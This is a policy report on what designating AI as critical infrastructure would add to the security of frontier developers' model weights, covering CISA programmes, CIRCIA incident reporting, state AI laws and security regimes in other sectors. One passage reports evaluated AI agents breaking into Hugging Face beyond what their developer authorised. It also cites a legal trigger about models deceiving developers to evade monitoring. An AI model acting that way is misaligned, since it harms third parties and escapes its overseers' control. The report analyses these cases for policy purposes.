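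CISA's *Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) Program* page describes CDM as a programme for government networks that gives participating agencies security tools and dashboards showing weaknesses in their systems. GAO also describes it as a programme for government networks. Johnson reported that designation would bring access to federal systems such as CDM, but CISA's description does not support this. Banks and power companies do not get CDM by belonging to a sector, and there is no sign that AI developers would.

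The nearest equivalent for private companies is CyberSentry. CISA installs sensors inside a company's network, compares the data with government information about attackers, and sends analysts to help if it finds an intruder. CISA's *CyberSentry Program* page describes the service as voluntary and free. CISA's *CyberSentry Program Launches Webpage* describes a case in which the agency discovered an attacker copying information out of a partner's network, and the partner isolated the infected systems that evening. An AI developer would want the same help to stop the theft of its model weights.

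Congress limited CyberSentry to participants that own or operate industrial control systems (the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines) that support national critical functions. The control systems for a data centre's power and cooling equipment might qualify if the AI developer owned the building. CISA could then also monitor the information systems that support that equipment, but the model weights would normally be on other machines. Designation might help a developer argue that its work was a national critical function, but the developer would still need to own or operate industrial control systems.

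The programme is also small, and its future is uncertain. CISA was looking for only "a select number" of additional partners. The programme's legal authority expires on 27 December 2028 under *Title 6, §665i* of the U.S. Code. In 2025 a contract lapse stopped a national laboratory from analysing CyberSentry data, though CISA told Cybersecurity Dive that the programme remained "fully operational".

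Belonging to a critical infrastructure sector does not guarantee a company help from CISA's commercial shared services. In September 2025, CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity Shared Services Program* fact sheet listed energy, water, communications, health care and transportation as target sectors, but not information technology. Congress funds the programme a year at a time, and CISA's *Piloting New Ground* describes its aim as helping the parts of the infrastructure community that need it most. A company that spends billions on computing would struggle to show that it belongs in that group.

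### Clearances and classified warnings

A developer's security team can study the attacks it sees and buy reports on attacks elsewhere, but it cannot buy U.S. intelligence on a foreign intelligence service's plans. Some of the developer's staff need security clearances to receive that information.

The U.S. Code's *Clearances* section requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to open the application process for security clearances to infrastructure owners and to "any other person that the Secretary determines appropriate". Developers therefore do not need designation to apply, but a federal official must nominate their staff. Under DHS's *Private Sector Clearance Program for Critical Infrastructure*, sector agencies and protective security advisers are among those who can nominate people for Secret clearances. Designation would help by giving developers an agency whose job included nominating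 their staff.

A separate Homeland Security programme, described in federal regulations on eCFR, shares classified cybersecurity information with employees of companies that own or operate critical infrastructure. This information would help little against ordinary criminals, whose methods security firms already track, but against a state it could be more useful than any of CISA's other services. For example, a developer's security chief who learned that a foreign intelligence service had infiltrated a chip supplier could stop using that supplier's equipment before anyone stole the developer's model weights.

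Classified warnings are often hard to act on. A company employee with a clearance might not be able to explain a warning to her engineers, because the people who could fix the problem have no clearance and the details that would help them would also expose the source. Some of the best intelligence will be classified above Secret. The agencies must also have the information and be willing to share it with a company.

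### The AI information-sharing centre

Industries run most information sharing and analysis centres, and can set them up without the government first creating a sector. In May 2026, AT&T and seven other communications companies set up a new centre, which their own security chiefs govern, according to ExecutiveBiz's *AT&T, Seven Others Establish C2 ISAC Cyber Group*.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the Department of Homeland Security to establish an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) with the Commerce Department's model testers and the Office of the National Cyber Director. In February 2026 Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, described it as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and had no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). No opening has been announced since. *Artificial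 Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (AI-ISAC, 2025) announced the October 2025 launch of a private body in Florida that has the same name but is separate from the planned government centre.

IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's centre for sharing threat information, has questioned whether another centre is necessary. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the centres that industries already have. That makes sense for a hospital facing attacks by criminals who use AI, since the hospital already has a centre. The argument is weaker for an AI developer whose employees have all received the same suspicious job offer, because the few companies that could recognise the pattern are its direct rivals.

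Those rivals could share security information without a federal centre, but they would want legal protection. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the administration's plans rely heavily on voluntary sharing under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. In November, Channel NewsAsia reported that the act was due to expire in December 2026.

Developers can also already report AI incidents to CISA. CISA's *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) explains how members of the agency's joint defence group can share information about an AI incident or vulnerability, including through an encrypted web form. Sharing this information would be most useful against criminals, who often reuse their methods on many targets. It would be less useful against a state that built a tool to attack one developer, because other developers might never encounter that tool.

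### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its policy statement includes protecting American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). However, the order does not instruct any agency to help developers guard their model weights. Most of its instructions to agencies concern using AI to protect the systems of others, such as federal agencies, rural hospitals and community banks.

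Section 3 sets up classified tests of AI models' abilities in cyber attack and defence. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) highlights that this role went to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Agencies share the results with developers "as appropriate". A developer that learned its new model was unusually good at breaking into networks would at least know which weights a foreign state was most likely to want.

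The same section provides for a voluntary arrangement in which developers can ask whether a model is covered and give the government access to it. Access lasts up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets it. The government must protect the developer's secrets and guard against its own insiders. If access meant handing over a copy of the weights, thieves could steal them from the government as well as from the developer. The order rules out using the section to create compulsory licensing, and it gives nobody a legally enforceable right to government help.

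Agencies had 60 days to design the arrangement. It was still not public in mid-July, but the White House had already restricted some releases by other means. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) mentions an export control ban on Anthropic, later lifted, and a request that OpenAI limit the release of its latest model. Developers deciding whether to volunteer would presumably have known about both actions.

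The order also created Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that it does not replace the existing channels for reporting flaws or active attacks. Developers and their customers benefit when someone fixes the software the developers run. These fixes also hinder criminals, who rely heavily on known flaws that companies have not patched. States may lose some of the secret flaws they use to break in, but Gold Eagle does not address spies who work inside companies.

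### Defence programmes and model testing

A developer that works for the Defense Department may get help that CISA does not offer. The department has a voluntary programme for sharing cyber threat information with defence contractors, and in 2023 it proposed to widen eligibility. The NSA also offers contractors free security services and threat information through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. These programmes were built for companies whose secrets foreign states want, so they suit the threat of model weight theft better than most civilian services do. A developer qualifies through its defence work, whether or not AI is designated a critical infrastructure sector.

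Google and Microsoft also agreed in May 2026 to give government testers access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. Such testing does not show how easily a spy could copy a model.

### What designation would add

The table compares the main kinds of help. The last two columns are judgments about what the help would add for a developer that can already afford good private security.

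| Help | Without designation | With designation | Against criminals | Against a state seeking weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Available | Little change | Some | Very little |
| Assessments and exercises | Available | Little change | Some | Little, unless they cover theft |
| Protective security advisers | At CISA's discretion | Perhaps sooner | Some, at buildings | Little |
| Incident response | At CISA's discretion | Perhaps higher priority | Some | Useful if CISA knows the attacker |
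| CyberSentry | Only with qualifying control systems | Same legal test | Useful | Potentially high, but probably on the wrong machines |
| Clearances and classified warnings | Possible with a nominator | Easier to find a nominator | Little | High |
| Information-sharing centre | Possible | Perhaps more federal support | Useful | Some |
| Executive order programmes | Voluntary | No change | Some, through patches | Little direct help |
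| Defence contractor programmes | Through defence work | No change | Useful | Potentially high |

The table omits help with vetting staff because none of these programmes exists to provide it. A developer can pay for a check of someone's criminal record and past jobs, but it cannot search intelligence files for contacts with a foreign spy service. A clearance investigation looks into such contacts, so clearing an employee gives the company some reassurance. But the government grants clearances so that people can see classified information, and it generally limits them to American citizens, which many frontier researchers are not. The government also normally tells an employer only whether the employee got the clearance, not what the investigation found.

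Homeland Security could probably give security clearances to more people at the leading developers under existing law, if it accepted access to model weights as a sufficient reason. A wider vetting service would probably need new legislation, with rules on who could be checked and how someone could challenge a bad result. Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would not provide either.

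Classified warnings require less new legislation, but officials must have the time and inclination to give them. The Congressional Research Service notes that in March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security directed agencies to hand most infrastructure risk management to the states. A state government might take over site visits and emergency exercises, but it could not tell OpenAI which of its engineers a foreign intelligence service was trying to recruit.

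## Cyber incident reporting under CIRCIA

Nearly everything CISA offers infrastructure owners is voluntary, but incident reporting under CIRCIA, a 2022 act, will be mandatory. Large frontier developers would probably have to report under it whether or not a president designates AI as a critical infrastructure sector.

### A rule still under review

No company has a duty under CIRCIA yet, because the duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. Congress left most of the details to CISA, which published a proposal in April 2024 but missed both the statutory deadline of October 2025 and its own target of May 2026, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). CISA also missed the September target, sending the final rule to the White House office that reviews federal regulations on 1 October 2026. The rule was still there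 on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), and no publication was known as of early December. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

CISA's 2024 proposal, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements*, is still the best guide to the final rule's contents, though the final criteria may be narrower. CISA estimated that the proposal would apply to about 316,000 organisations, a figure that Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) repeats. Both industry and Congress objected to the proposal's breadth. In February 2026 CISA asked for suggestions on "refining the scope and burden" of the rule, according to Mondaq's *CISA Announces Town Halls Seeking Input On CIRCIA Implementation*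 (2026). More than 1,200 people took part in the meetings that followed in June. In September National Cyber Director Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

Meanwhile, private companies report incidents to CISA voluntarily. On 9 November CISA introduced a more detailed form for these reports, which includes a question about whether an insider was involved. A developer that discovered a theft of its weights today could fill in the form, but CIRCIA would not yet require it to report the theft.

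### Would a new designation bring AI under the act?

The wording of CIRCIA makes it doubtful that incident reporting would extend to a new AI sector, though ARI assumes it would. The act applies to entities in a critical infrastructure sector "as defined in Presidential Policy Directive 21", which President Obama issued in February 2013. That directive lists 16 sectors, and AI is not one of them. NSM-22 replaced the directive in April 2024, a few weeks after CISA published its proposal, but Congress did not update the act. If a president added AI as a seventeenth sector, it would be on the new list but not on the one the act cites.

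ARI could answer that the 2013 directive allowed the Secretary of Homeland Security to approve changes to the sectors, so a later addition might still count as a sector under it. That argument is harder to make now that the directive is no longer in force. A court might also decide that Congress meant whatever list was current. But American courts usually read a reference to a particular law as meaning the version in force at the time, and Congress could easily have added "or any successor". A company that did not want to report could therefore plausibly argue that CIRCIA did not cover it. Congress would have to add a sentence to the act to be sure that it covered a new AI sector.

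This point matters less because frontier developers already seem to belong to the Information Technology sector. CISA proposed to determine membership using the plans that companies and officials had written together for each sector. Many of these plans date from 2015, and they were not written to define the sectors for regulatory purposes, as Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* points out. They are too old to be useful on frontier models specifically, but they describe the sectors very broadly. Restaurants, casinos and funeral homes each belong to a sector. CISA's examples of organisations that generally belong to none are advertising firms, law firms, political parties, graphic design firms, think tanks and public interest groups. A company that trains models and sells access to them would struggle to present itself as any of these. Google is a possible exception because it sells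 advertising, but it also sells a great deal of software.

CISA also refused to limit the rule to owners of critical infrastructure, reasoning that Congress had written "in a critical infrastructure sector" when it could have used the narrower term. The acting director's view that AI is a product of infrastructure, and not infrastructure itself, would therefore not excuse a developer from reporting, since the developer would only have to be in the sector.

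### Size, federal customers and sensitive software

A company in one of the sectors would have to report if it met either the proposal's size test or one of its industry criteria.

The size limit is the Small Business Administration's cutoff for a small business, which varies by industry. For software publishers it was $47 million in annual revenue when Venable (2024) summarised the proposal. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta exceed that many times over. The limit is less than a tenth of the $500 million in the state AI laws and has no compute threshold alongside it, so it would also cover many software companies that have never trained a frontier model. Mistral may exceed it too, although CISA reads the act as applying only to organisations with legal standing in the United States.

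Four criteria for information technology apply regardless of a company's size. Two concern industrial control equipment and internet domain names, which have little to do with frontier AI. A third applies to any company that "knowingly" provides information technology to the federal government. The leading developers sell to federal agencies, so they would meet it. A start-up might not meet it if it didn't know that an agency was using its model inside another company's product.

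The remaining criterion covers companies that develop and still sell, license or maintain software with sensitive functions, such as running with elevated privileges, controlling access to data, or directly accessing computing or networking resources. Software that directly depends on components with these functions also counts. An AI coding assistant that runs commands on a customer's computer seems to fit. It is less clear whether a chatbot on a web page does, though few developers now sell only that. Separately, any contractor that must already report cyber incidents to the Pentagon would have to report under CIRCIA.

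The leading developers would probably still have to report if CISA narrowed the rule, because they qualify in more than one way. They would be covered through their federal customers if CISA dropped the size test, and through their size if it dropped the software criterion. Limiting the rule to owners of critical infrastructure, which CISA rejected in 2024, would be the change most likely to exempt them. Officials would then have to decide whether a frontier model is critical, and a designation could help settle that if it fell within the sectors that the act recognises.

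A small company with an exceptional unreleased model and no customers would fall outside the proposal, even though the act requires CISA to consider how likely a foreign country is to target each type of company. As an example of a company that could qualify, CISA describes one with "sensitive intellectual property" whose compromise would harm national or economic security. A laboratory with valuable model weights fits that description, but none of the proposed technology criteria refers to such property.

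### Which incidents count as substantial

The proposal defines a cyber incident as something that actually jeopardises, without lawful authority, an information system or the integrity, confidentiality or availability of the information on it. A company would have to report only a *substantial* incident, meaning one that leads to at least one of the following:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the company's systems or network;
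- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations;
- a disruption of its ability to do business or to deliver goods or services;
- unauthorised access to its systems or non-public information through a compromised cloud company, other outside host or managed service provider, or through a compromise in its supply chain.

This definition suits model weights much better than the definition of critical infrastructure does, because the first result on CISA's list includes a loss of confidentiality even when service continues. CISA says that a large data breach, any other "meaningful exfiltration" of data, or an intruder's persistent access to a company's systems would typically count. Whether a smaller loss is substantial depends on the type and volume of the information, the duration, and the effect.

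The volume of a developer's secret data is a poor guide to its value. A model's weights may fill a terabyte, while a description of the training method that made the model so capable might fit in a short document. Because CISA refers to the *type* of information, losing that document could count as a substantial loss, but a company's lawyers could reasonably disagree.

The fourth result has no severity threshold, because Congress wanted to know about attacks that spread from one supplier to many customers. The SolarWinds attack, in which hackers hid malicious code in a company's software updates, was one of the main reasons for the act. Frontier developers often rent computing from cloud companies. If an intruder came in through one of those companies, the developer would have to report even limited access to its systems. It would have to report the same access through a flaw in its own code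 only if the intrusion did substantial damage.

Congress deliberately left near misses out of CIRCIA. The general federal definition of an incident includes events that "imminently" jeopardise a system, but CIRCIA's definition does not. CISA therefore says that companies would not normally report blocked phishing emails, failed attempts to get into their systems, or stolen passwords that they cancelled before anyone used them.

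### Deadlines, records and enforcement

A company would have 72 hours to report a substantial incident, starting when it "reasonably believes" one has happened, even if it does not yet know the cause. It would have to report a ransom payment within 24 hours of paying, even if the attack was not otherwise serious enough to report. That deadline would probably apply to a developer that paid a hacker not to publish stolen weights, since the proposal defines ransomware attacks to include extortion through a breach of confidentiality.

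The company submits the report to CISA through a web form. It must describe, as far as it knows, the affected systems and their locations, when the intrusion began and was detected, what kinds of information the intruder took, which flaws the intruder used, what defences were in place, and who might be responsible. A developer's report would therefore describe how it protects its weights and where that protection failed, which would make CISA a worthwhile target for the same spies. The act gives the reports some legal protection, including from freedom of information requests, but this would not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing them.

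The company would then have to send updates promptly whenever it learned something substantially new, until it told CISA that the incident was over and "fully mitigated and resolved". That endpoint works for a ransomware attack, but a theft of weights is never fully resolved in this sense. Read literally, the duty to send updates could last for as long as the stolen model was worth using.

The company must also keep its evidence for at least two years after its last required report. This includes logs, copies of malicious software, messages from the attacker, and information about the stolen files, such as their names and sizes. It would not have to create new records, so a developer that kept poor logs of outgoing data would have little evidence for CISA to study.

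If CISA had reason to believe that a company had failed to report, enforcement would go in steps:

1. CISA's director could send a request for information, which the company could not appeal.
2. If the reply was late or inadequate, the director could issue a subpoena, no sooner than 72 hours after serving the request. The company would have seven days to ask the director to withdraw it.
3. If the company ignored the subpoena, the director could ask the Attorney General to enforce it in a federal court, which could punish disobedience as contempt.

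The proposal contains no fine for reporting late, but the director would have to refer serious cases to the officials who can bar a company from federal contracts. A developer with large government customers would probably fear that more than a fine. Lying in a report would be a crime. Emil Sayegh, whose firm CyberSheath works on cybersecurity compliance, told Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) that the act would make CISA "a meaningful enforcement authority". He is right about incidents that come to light in some other way, such as through the press or an intelligence agency, but CISA could not send a request about a theft that only the victim knew of.

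Other federal reporting duties would continue. Companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose material incidents to investors within four business days, and defence contractors must report to the Pentagon within 72 hours. A company could satisfy CIRCIA by reporting to another federal agency, but only if CISA had an agreement with that agency and the two reports were substantially similar. The proposal has no such exception for reports to a state government.

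### Four cases

The table applies the proposed rule to four incidents, on the assumption that each victim is large enough to qualify.

| Incident | Who would report to CISA | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder copies weights, no outage | The developer | Whether it notices |
| Failed intrusion | Nobody | Whether the intruder really got nothing |
| Insider leaks secrets | The developer, if files left its systems | Whether the loss was substantial |
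| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, perhaps some of its customers | Whether OpenAI had an incident of its own |

An intrusion can be reportable even if it never reaches the model weights. CISA says even brief access to high-value systems, such as those holding administrators' credentials, could be a substantial loss of confidentiality. A developer would often have to report an intruder caught inside its network before reaching the weights, but not one blocked at the perimeter.

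An insider may be allowed to read a file but not to copy it elsewhere. The proposal does not discuss this exact case, but it says that an employee's unauthorised access could qualify if the damage was substantial, and copying weights to a personal account surely jeopardises their confidentiality "without lawful authority". In the case of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, the 72-hour reporting period would have started only when Google detected unauthorised uploads, long after the alleged copying began. An employee who tells a rival about a training method in conversation does not cause a reportable cyber incident, because no information system is involved.

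Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other organisations. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

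CIRCIA imposed no duty on anyone in July because its reporting rule was not in force. Under the proposed rule, Hugging Face would have had 72 hours to report to CISA after it reasonably believed that a substantial incident had occurred. It would also have had to update CISA once it learned who was responsible. Customers with private files on the site might also have had to report if the agents reached those files, because the proposal covers unauthorised access through a compromised hosting provider.

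OpenAI's position is much less clear. The duty falls on the company that experiences the incident, and every result on CISA's list concerns that company's own systems or business. The agents arguably jeopardised OpenAI's systems too, since they acted outside what OpenAI had authorised. But OpenAI was running the agents on its own machines, and the proposal excludes good-faith activity that a system's owner has specifically requested. That exclusion exists for companies that hire hackers to test their defences. It would not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which had requested nothing, but it could cover what happened inside OpenAI. OpenAI would probably have had no duty to report, although from 20 July it knew more about the attacker than Hugging Face could.

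### The California and New York laws

The state AI laws fill only part of this gap, although they focus on the developer whose model caused the harm.

| | Proposed CIRCIA rule | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | Critical safety incident involving a frontier model | Much the same as California's |
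| Deadline | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a ransom payment | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | CISA | Office of Emergency Services, or a public safety authority in the 24-hour cases | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| In force | Not yet | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The third is loss of control of a model that results in death or injury. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls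 or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to produce such behaviour does not count.

A foreign state that quietly copied a model's weights would not trigger the California law, since nobody would be hurt at the time. If the state later used the model to attack a hospital and patients died, the developer might have a duty to report, but only after learning that the attacker had used its stolen model. The federal rule would be far more useful than either state law for theft of weights, even though it was not written with AI developers in mind.

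Only the fourth trigger in SB 53 could plausibly cover the Hugging Face incident. The agents were being evaluated, but an evaluation of hacking skill is not obviously one designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI could argue that breaking into one company does not show a materially higher risk of a billion-dollar disaster. If the trigger applied, OpenAI had 15 days to report the incident after discovering it on 20 July, which gave it until 4 August. California exempts these reports from its public records law, so outsiders cannot use that law to find out whether OpenAI filed one. The state will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027.

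New York's deadline is much shorter, but a faster deadline does not help if the incident never meets the definition.

### What would still go unreported

The largest gap is undetected theft. The 72-hour reporting period starts only when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, which may be years after a state-backed group got in. The rule would not require developers to look for intruders and could even discourage a careless company from looking very hard, although a company that had spent billions on a model would have its own reasons to look.

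The reports would also leave out failed attempts. This is sensible for most industries, because CISA would otherwise receive more reports of blocked phishing emails than it could handle. But there are only a few frontier AI developers, and a foreign intelligence service that fails at one will probably try the next. Failed attempts against three developers might be the only warning before a fourth attempt succeeds, and each developer would see only the attempt against itself.

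Distillation would probably not have to be reported either, because someone who does it through fraudulent accounts violates the developer's terms of service but does not clearly break into a system. The proposal's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes actions that solely violate consumer terms of service. Its definition of an incident has no such exclusion, so a developer could voluntarily report distillation as an incident, but CISA probably could not require it to.

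Poisoned training data is harder to classify. If a saboteur broke into the developer's storage and altered the data, the loss of integrity would be reportable if substantial. But nobody enters the developer's systems when a saboteur posts poisoned text on a public website and the developer collects it. CISA's definition of a supply chain compromise might be read broadly enough to cover this, but it requires a cyber incident somewhere in the chain, and posting text on one's own website is not one by any ordinary reading.

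A new AI sector would not close any of these gaps, even if Congress made sure that CIRCIA applied to it, because the gaps come from the definition of a substantial incident rather than the list of sectors. CISA has some freedom to decide which companies must report but less to decide what they must report, because it reads the act as forbidding it to require reports of incidents that did no actual harm. Requiring companies to report failed attacks on model weights, or attacks by AI agents on somebody else, would need a different law.

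## Binding security rules in other US sectors as models

The electricity grid, pipelines, chemical sites and nuclear plants all belong to critical infrastructure sectors and have had binding federal security rules. Those rules came from statutes that gave an agency power over each industry, not from the sector designations. ARI implicitly accepts this, since it looks to Congress as well as the President for security baselines.

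Water is also a designated critical infrastructure sector, but it has no comparable statute for cybersecurity. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to use its existing powers over drinking water to make states check cybersecurity during routine inspections of water systems. Three states sued, a federal appeals court suspended the policy, and the agency withdrew it that October.

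| | Electricity grid | Pipelines | Chemical sites, until 2023 | Nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Energy Policy Act of 2005 | Aviation and Transportation Security Act of 2001 | Appropriations act of 2006, replaced in 2014 | Atomic Energy Act of 1954, amended in 2005 |
| Who writes the standard | An industry body, subject to a regulator's approval | Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | Department of Homeland Security | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
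| Grading | High, medium or low impact | About 100 operators that TSA considers critical | Four risk tiers | By type of site and the material it holds |
| Checks | Audits | Approved plans, inspections | Approved plans, inspections | Resident inspectors, mock attacks |
| Maximum penalty | Over $1.5 million per violation per day | About $10,000 per violation before inflation adjustments | $25,000 a day before inflation adjustments, or closure | Over $300,000 per violation per day, or loss of licence |
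| Time from statute to rule | 29 months | Nearly 20 years | 6 months | About 19 months for the 2005 changes |

### Electricity: the industry drafts

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) authority to approve mandatory cybersecurity standards for the high-voltage grid, as FERC's *Cyber and Grid Security* explains. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit that FERC has certified for this role, drafts the standards, and the industry votes on them. FERC can approve a standard or send it back, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electric Grid Cybersecurity*. Once FERC approves a standard, grid owners and operators must follow it.

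FERC approved the first set in January 2008 while ordering NERC to make significant changes. Utilities then had about two more years to comply fully.

Since 2016 the standards have graded computer systems by how much harm their loss or misuse could do to the grid. Large control centres rank as high impact. A power plant's systems generally rank as medium if they could affect 1,500 megawatts or more. Low-impact systems face far fewer requirements, which saves small operators money, but an attacker could hit many small sites at once. In 2019 GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* recommended that FERC study that risk and consider whether more sites should have to meet the full standards, and FERC agreed.

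NERC's regional bodies audit the larger operators about every three years, and FERC leads some audits itself. In 2019 one utility agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations. FERC staff reported that most of the cybersecurity measures they audited in 2024 met the requirements, though some potential violations and security risks remained. Their next report, *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025), found much the same, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025). These results show that utilities mostly follow the rules, but not how many intrusions the rules have prevented.

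Critics have long complained that the standards lag behind threats. The first ones dealt mainly with cybersecurity, and the need for physical standards became clear only after a 2013 rifle attack on a substation in Metcalf, California, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). A mandatory physical standard followed in 2015 (Congressional Research Service, *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security*). NERC drafted it less than three months after FERC ordered it.

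Another complaint is that companies aim to pass audits instead of stopping attackers. In 2015 the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity Issues for the Bulk Power System* noted that intrusions had still been possible under mandatory standards, although they might not have disrupted the grid significantly. It also described the incoming version of the standards as a move from bare compliance towards the grid's actual security needs. FERC's audit reports now recommend general security improvements as well as ways to comply.

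Industry drafting would suit AI because the developers' own engineers know best how a training cluster works. But hundreds of companies with different interests vote on NERC's standards, whereas a vote among frontier developers might involve five companies that would all prefer a standard that is cheap to meet. An AI drafting body would need outside security specialists with real voting power, and the regulator would need the power, which FERC lacks, to write a standard itself if the industry's draft was late or weak.

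### Pipelines: rules within weeks

Criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline on 7 May 2021, and TSA issued its first binding pipeline directive three weeks later. It could move this fast because the 2001 act lets it issue security directives without public comment when they are needed immediately. A directive lapses after 90 days unless a board of senior officials ratifies it.

The May directive required each operator to report incidents, name a coordinator, and review its weaknesses. A July directive added technical measures, and operators objected that some of its detailed rules on passwords and software updates suited offices better than the machines that run a pipeline. In July 2022 TSA replaced most of those rules with required outcomes. For example, an operator must separate its networks well enough to keep the pipeline running if intruders get into its office computers. Each operator writes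 a plan for achieving the outcomes, and TSA approves the plan and inspects for compliance with it.

TSA notifies each covered operator individually, so coverage does not depend on companies' assessments of themselves. Federal auditors found in 2018 that, under the earlier voluntary guidelines, the operators of at least 34 of the 100 most critical pipeline systems had identified no critical facilities. They also found that TSA's pipeline security staff had shrunk to one person in 2014.

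There is little public evidence on whether the directives have made pipelines safer, because TSA treats most inspection results as sensitive. The directives also expire after a year, so the agency has had to keep renewing them. In November 2024 it proposed a permanent regulation that would also cover railways and bus companies.

An agency would need Congress to have already given it similar emergency power to respond as quickly to a theft of model weights. The 2022 rewrite suggests that rules issued under that power should be temporary, because officials writing in a hurry are likely to get some details wrong.

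### Chemicals: tiers and theft

In October 2006 Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security six months to write security rules for high-risk chemical sites, and the department met the deadline. Any site that held more than a set amount of any of about 300 listed chemicals had to fill in an online questionnaire. The department then decided whether the site was high-risk and, if so, put it in one of four tiers. About 3,200 sites were in the programme when it lapsed.

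The department listed chemicals separately according to what an attacker might do with them, such as release them on the spot or steal them for use elsewhere. For chlorine, the threshold was 2,500 pounds for release but only 500 pounds for theft, because a thief can do harm with much less than it takes to endanger a neighbourhood. A site with too little chlorine to meet the release threshold could therefore still have had to guard against theft. Such a site is the closest parallel to a small AI developer that has few customers but a model worth stealing.

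Sites had to meet 18 performance standards, including preventing theft and checking staff against the federal terrorist watch list. By law, the department could not reject a site's plan for lacking a particular measure, so each site could choose its own methods. Many sites moved to a lower tier or left the programme by holding less of a dangerous chemical. Similarly, RAND advises AI developers to keep few copies of their model weights.

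The department issued the rules quickly but was slow to enforce them. It approved its first security plan only in 2012, and a year later federal auditors estimated that the remaining reviews would take seven to nine years. In April 2013 a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. Its owner had never filed the questionnaire, and the department had not noticed. The department later worked through its backlog much faster than the auditors had expected. But in 2018 auditors found that it still did not measure how much the programme had reduced sites' vulnerability, and the department agreed to improve its measure.

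Better evidence that inspections mattered came after July 2023, when the programme lapsed because one senator blocked its extension. CISA said it would normally have carried out about 160 inspections a month, and that more than a third of past inspections had found at least one security gap. It had also been checking about 9,000 names a month against the watch list. Both checks stopped when the programme lapsed, although the chemicals were still as dangerous. A law on AI weights should therefore not be allowed to expire because a single senator blocks its extension.

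### Nuclear plants: a defined attacker

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells operators what kind of attacker they must be able to defeat. Its regulations call this the design basis threat. The public version describes a well-trained group that is willing to kill and be killed, may attack from several directions, and may have vehicle bombs and help from an insider. Operators must also protect against cyberattacks. The commission keeps the number of attackers and their exact weapons secret.

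For sites that hold enough weapons-usable material, the regulations define a separate attacker who wants to steal it. Power plants, by contrast, mainly have to prevent sabotage.

The commission permanently stations inspectors at power plants, and at least once every three years a mock attack force tries to defeat each plant's guards. In the 1990s, mock attackers exposed significant weaknesses in nearly half of the exercises. The commission has reported far fewer failures under the tougher regime it introduced after the September 2001 attacks. The two sets of exercises are not strictly comparable, but this is still better evidence of improved security than any of the other three regimes has produced.

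Critics have objected that operators know the dates of the exercises in advance, and that for some years the mock attackers worked for a company that also guarded many of the plants. The commission replied that advance notice was necessary for safety and that its own staff designed and judged the exercises. In 2006 federal auditors reported that the commission had dropped some weapons from the threat after the industry objected, making it appear that the industry had influenced the decision. The commission said it had to judge what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defend against.

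That judgment would be much harder for AI. Under another nuclear regulation, from 1967, operators need not design their plants to withstand attack by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. The government takes responsibility for that threat. An AI rule with the same exemption would not cover the attackers who most want the model weights.

### A tiered standard for model weights

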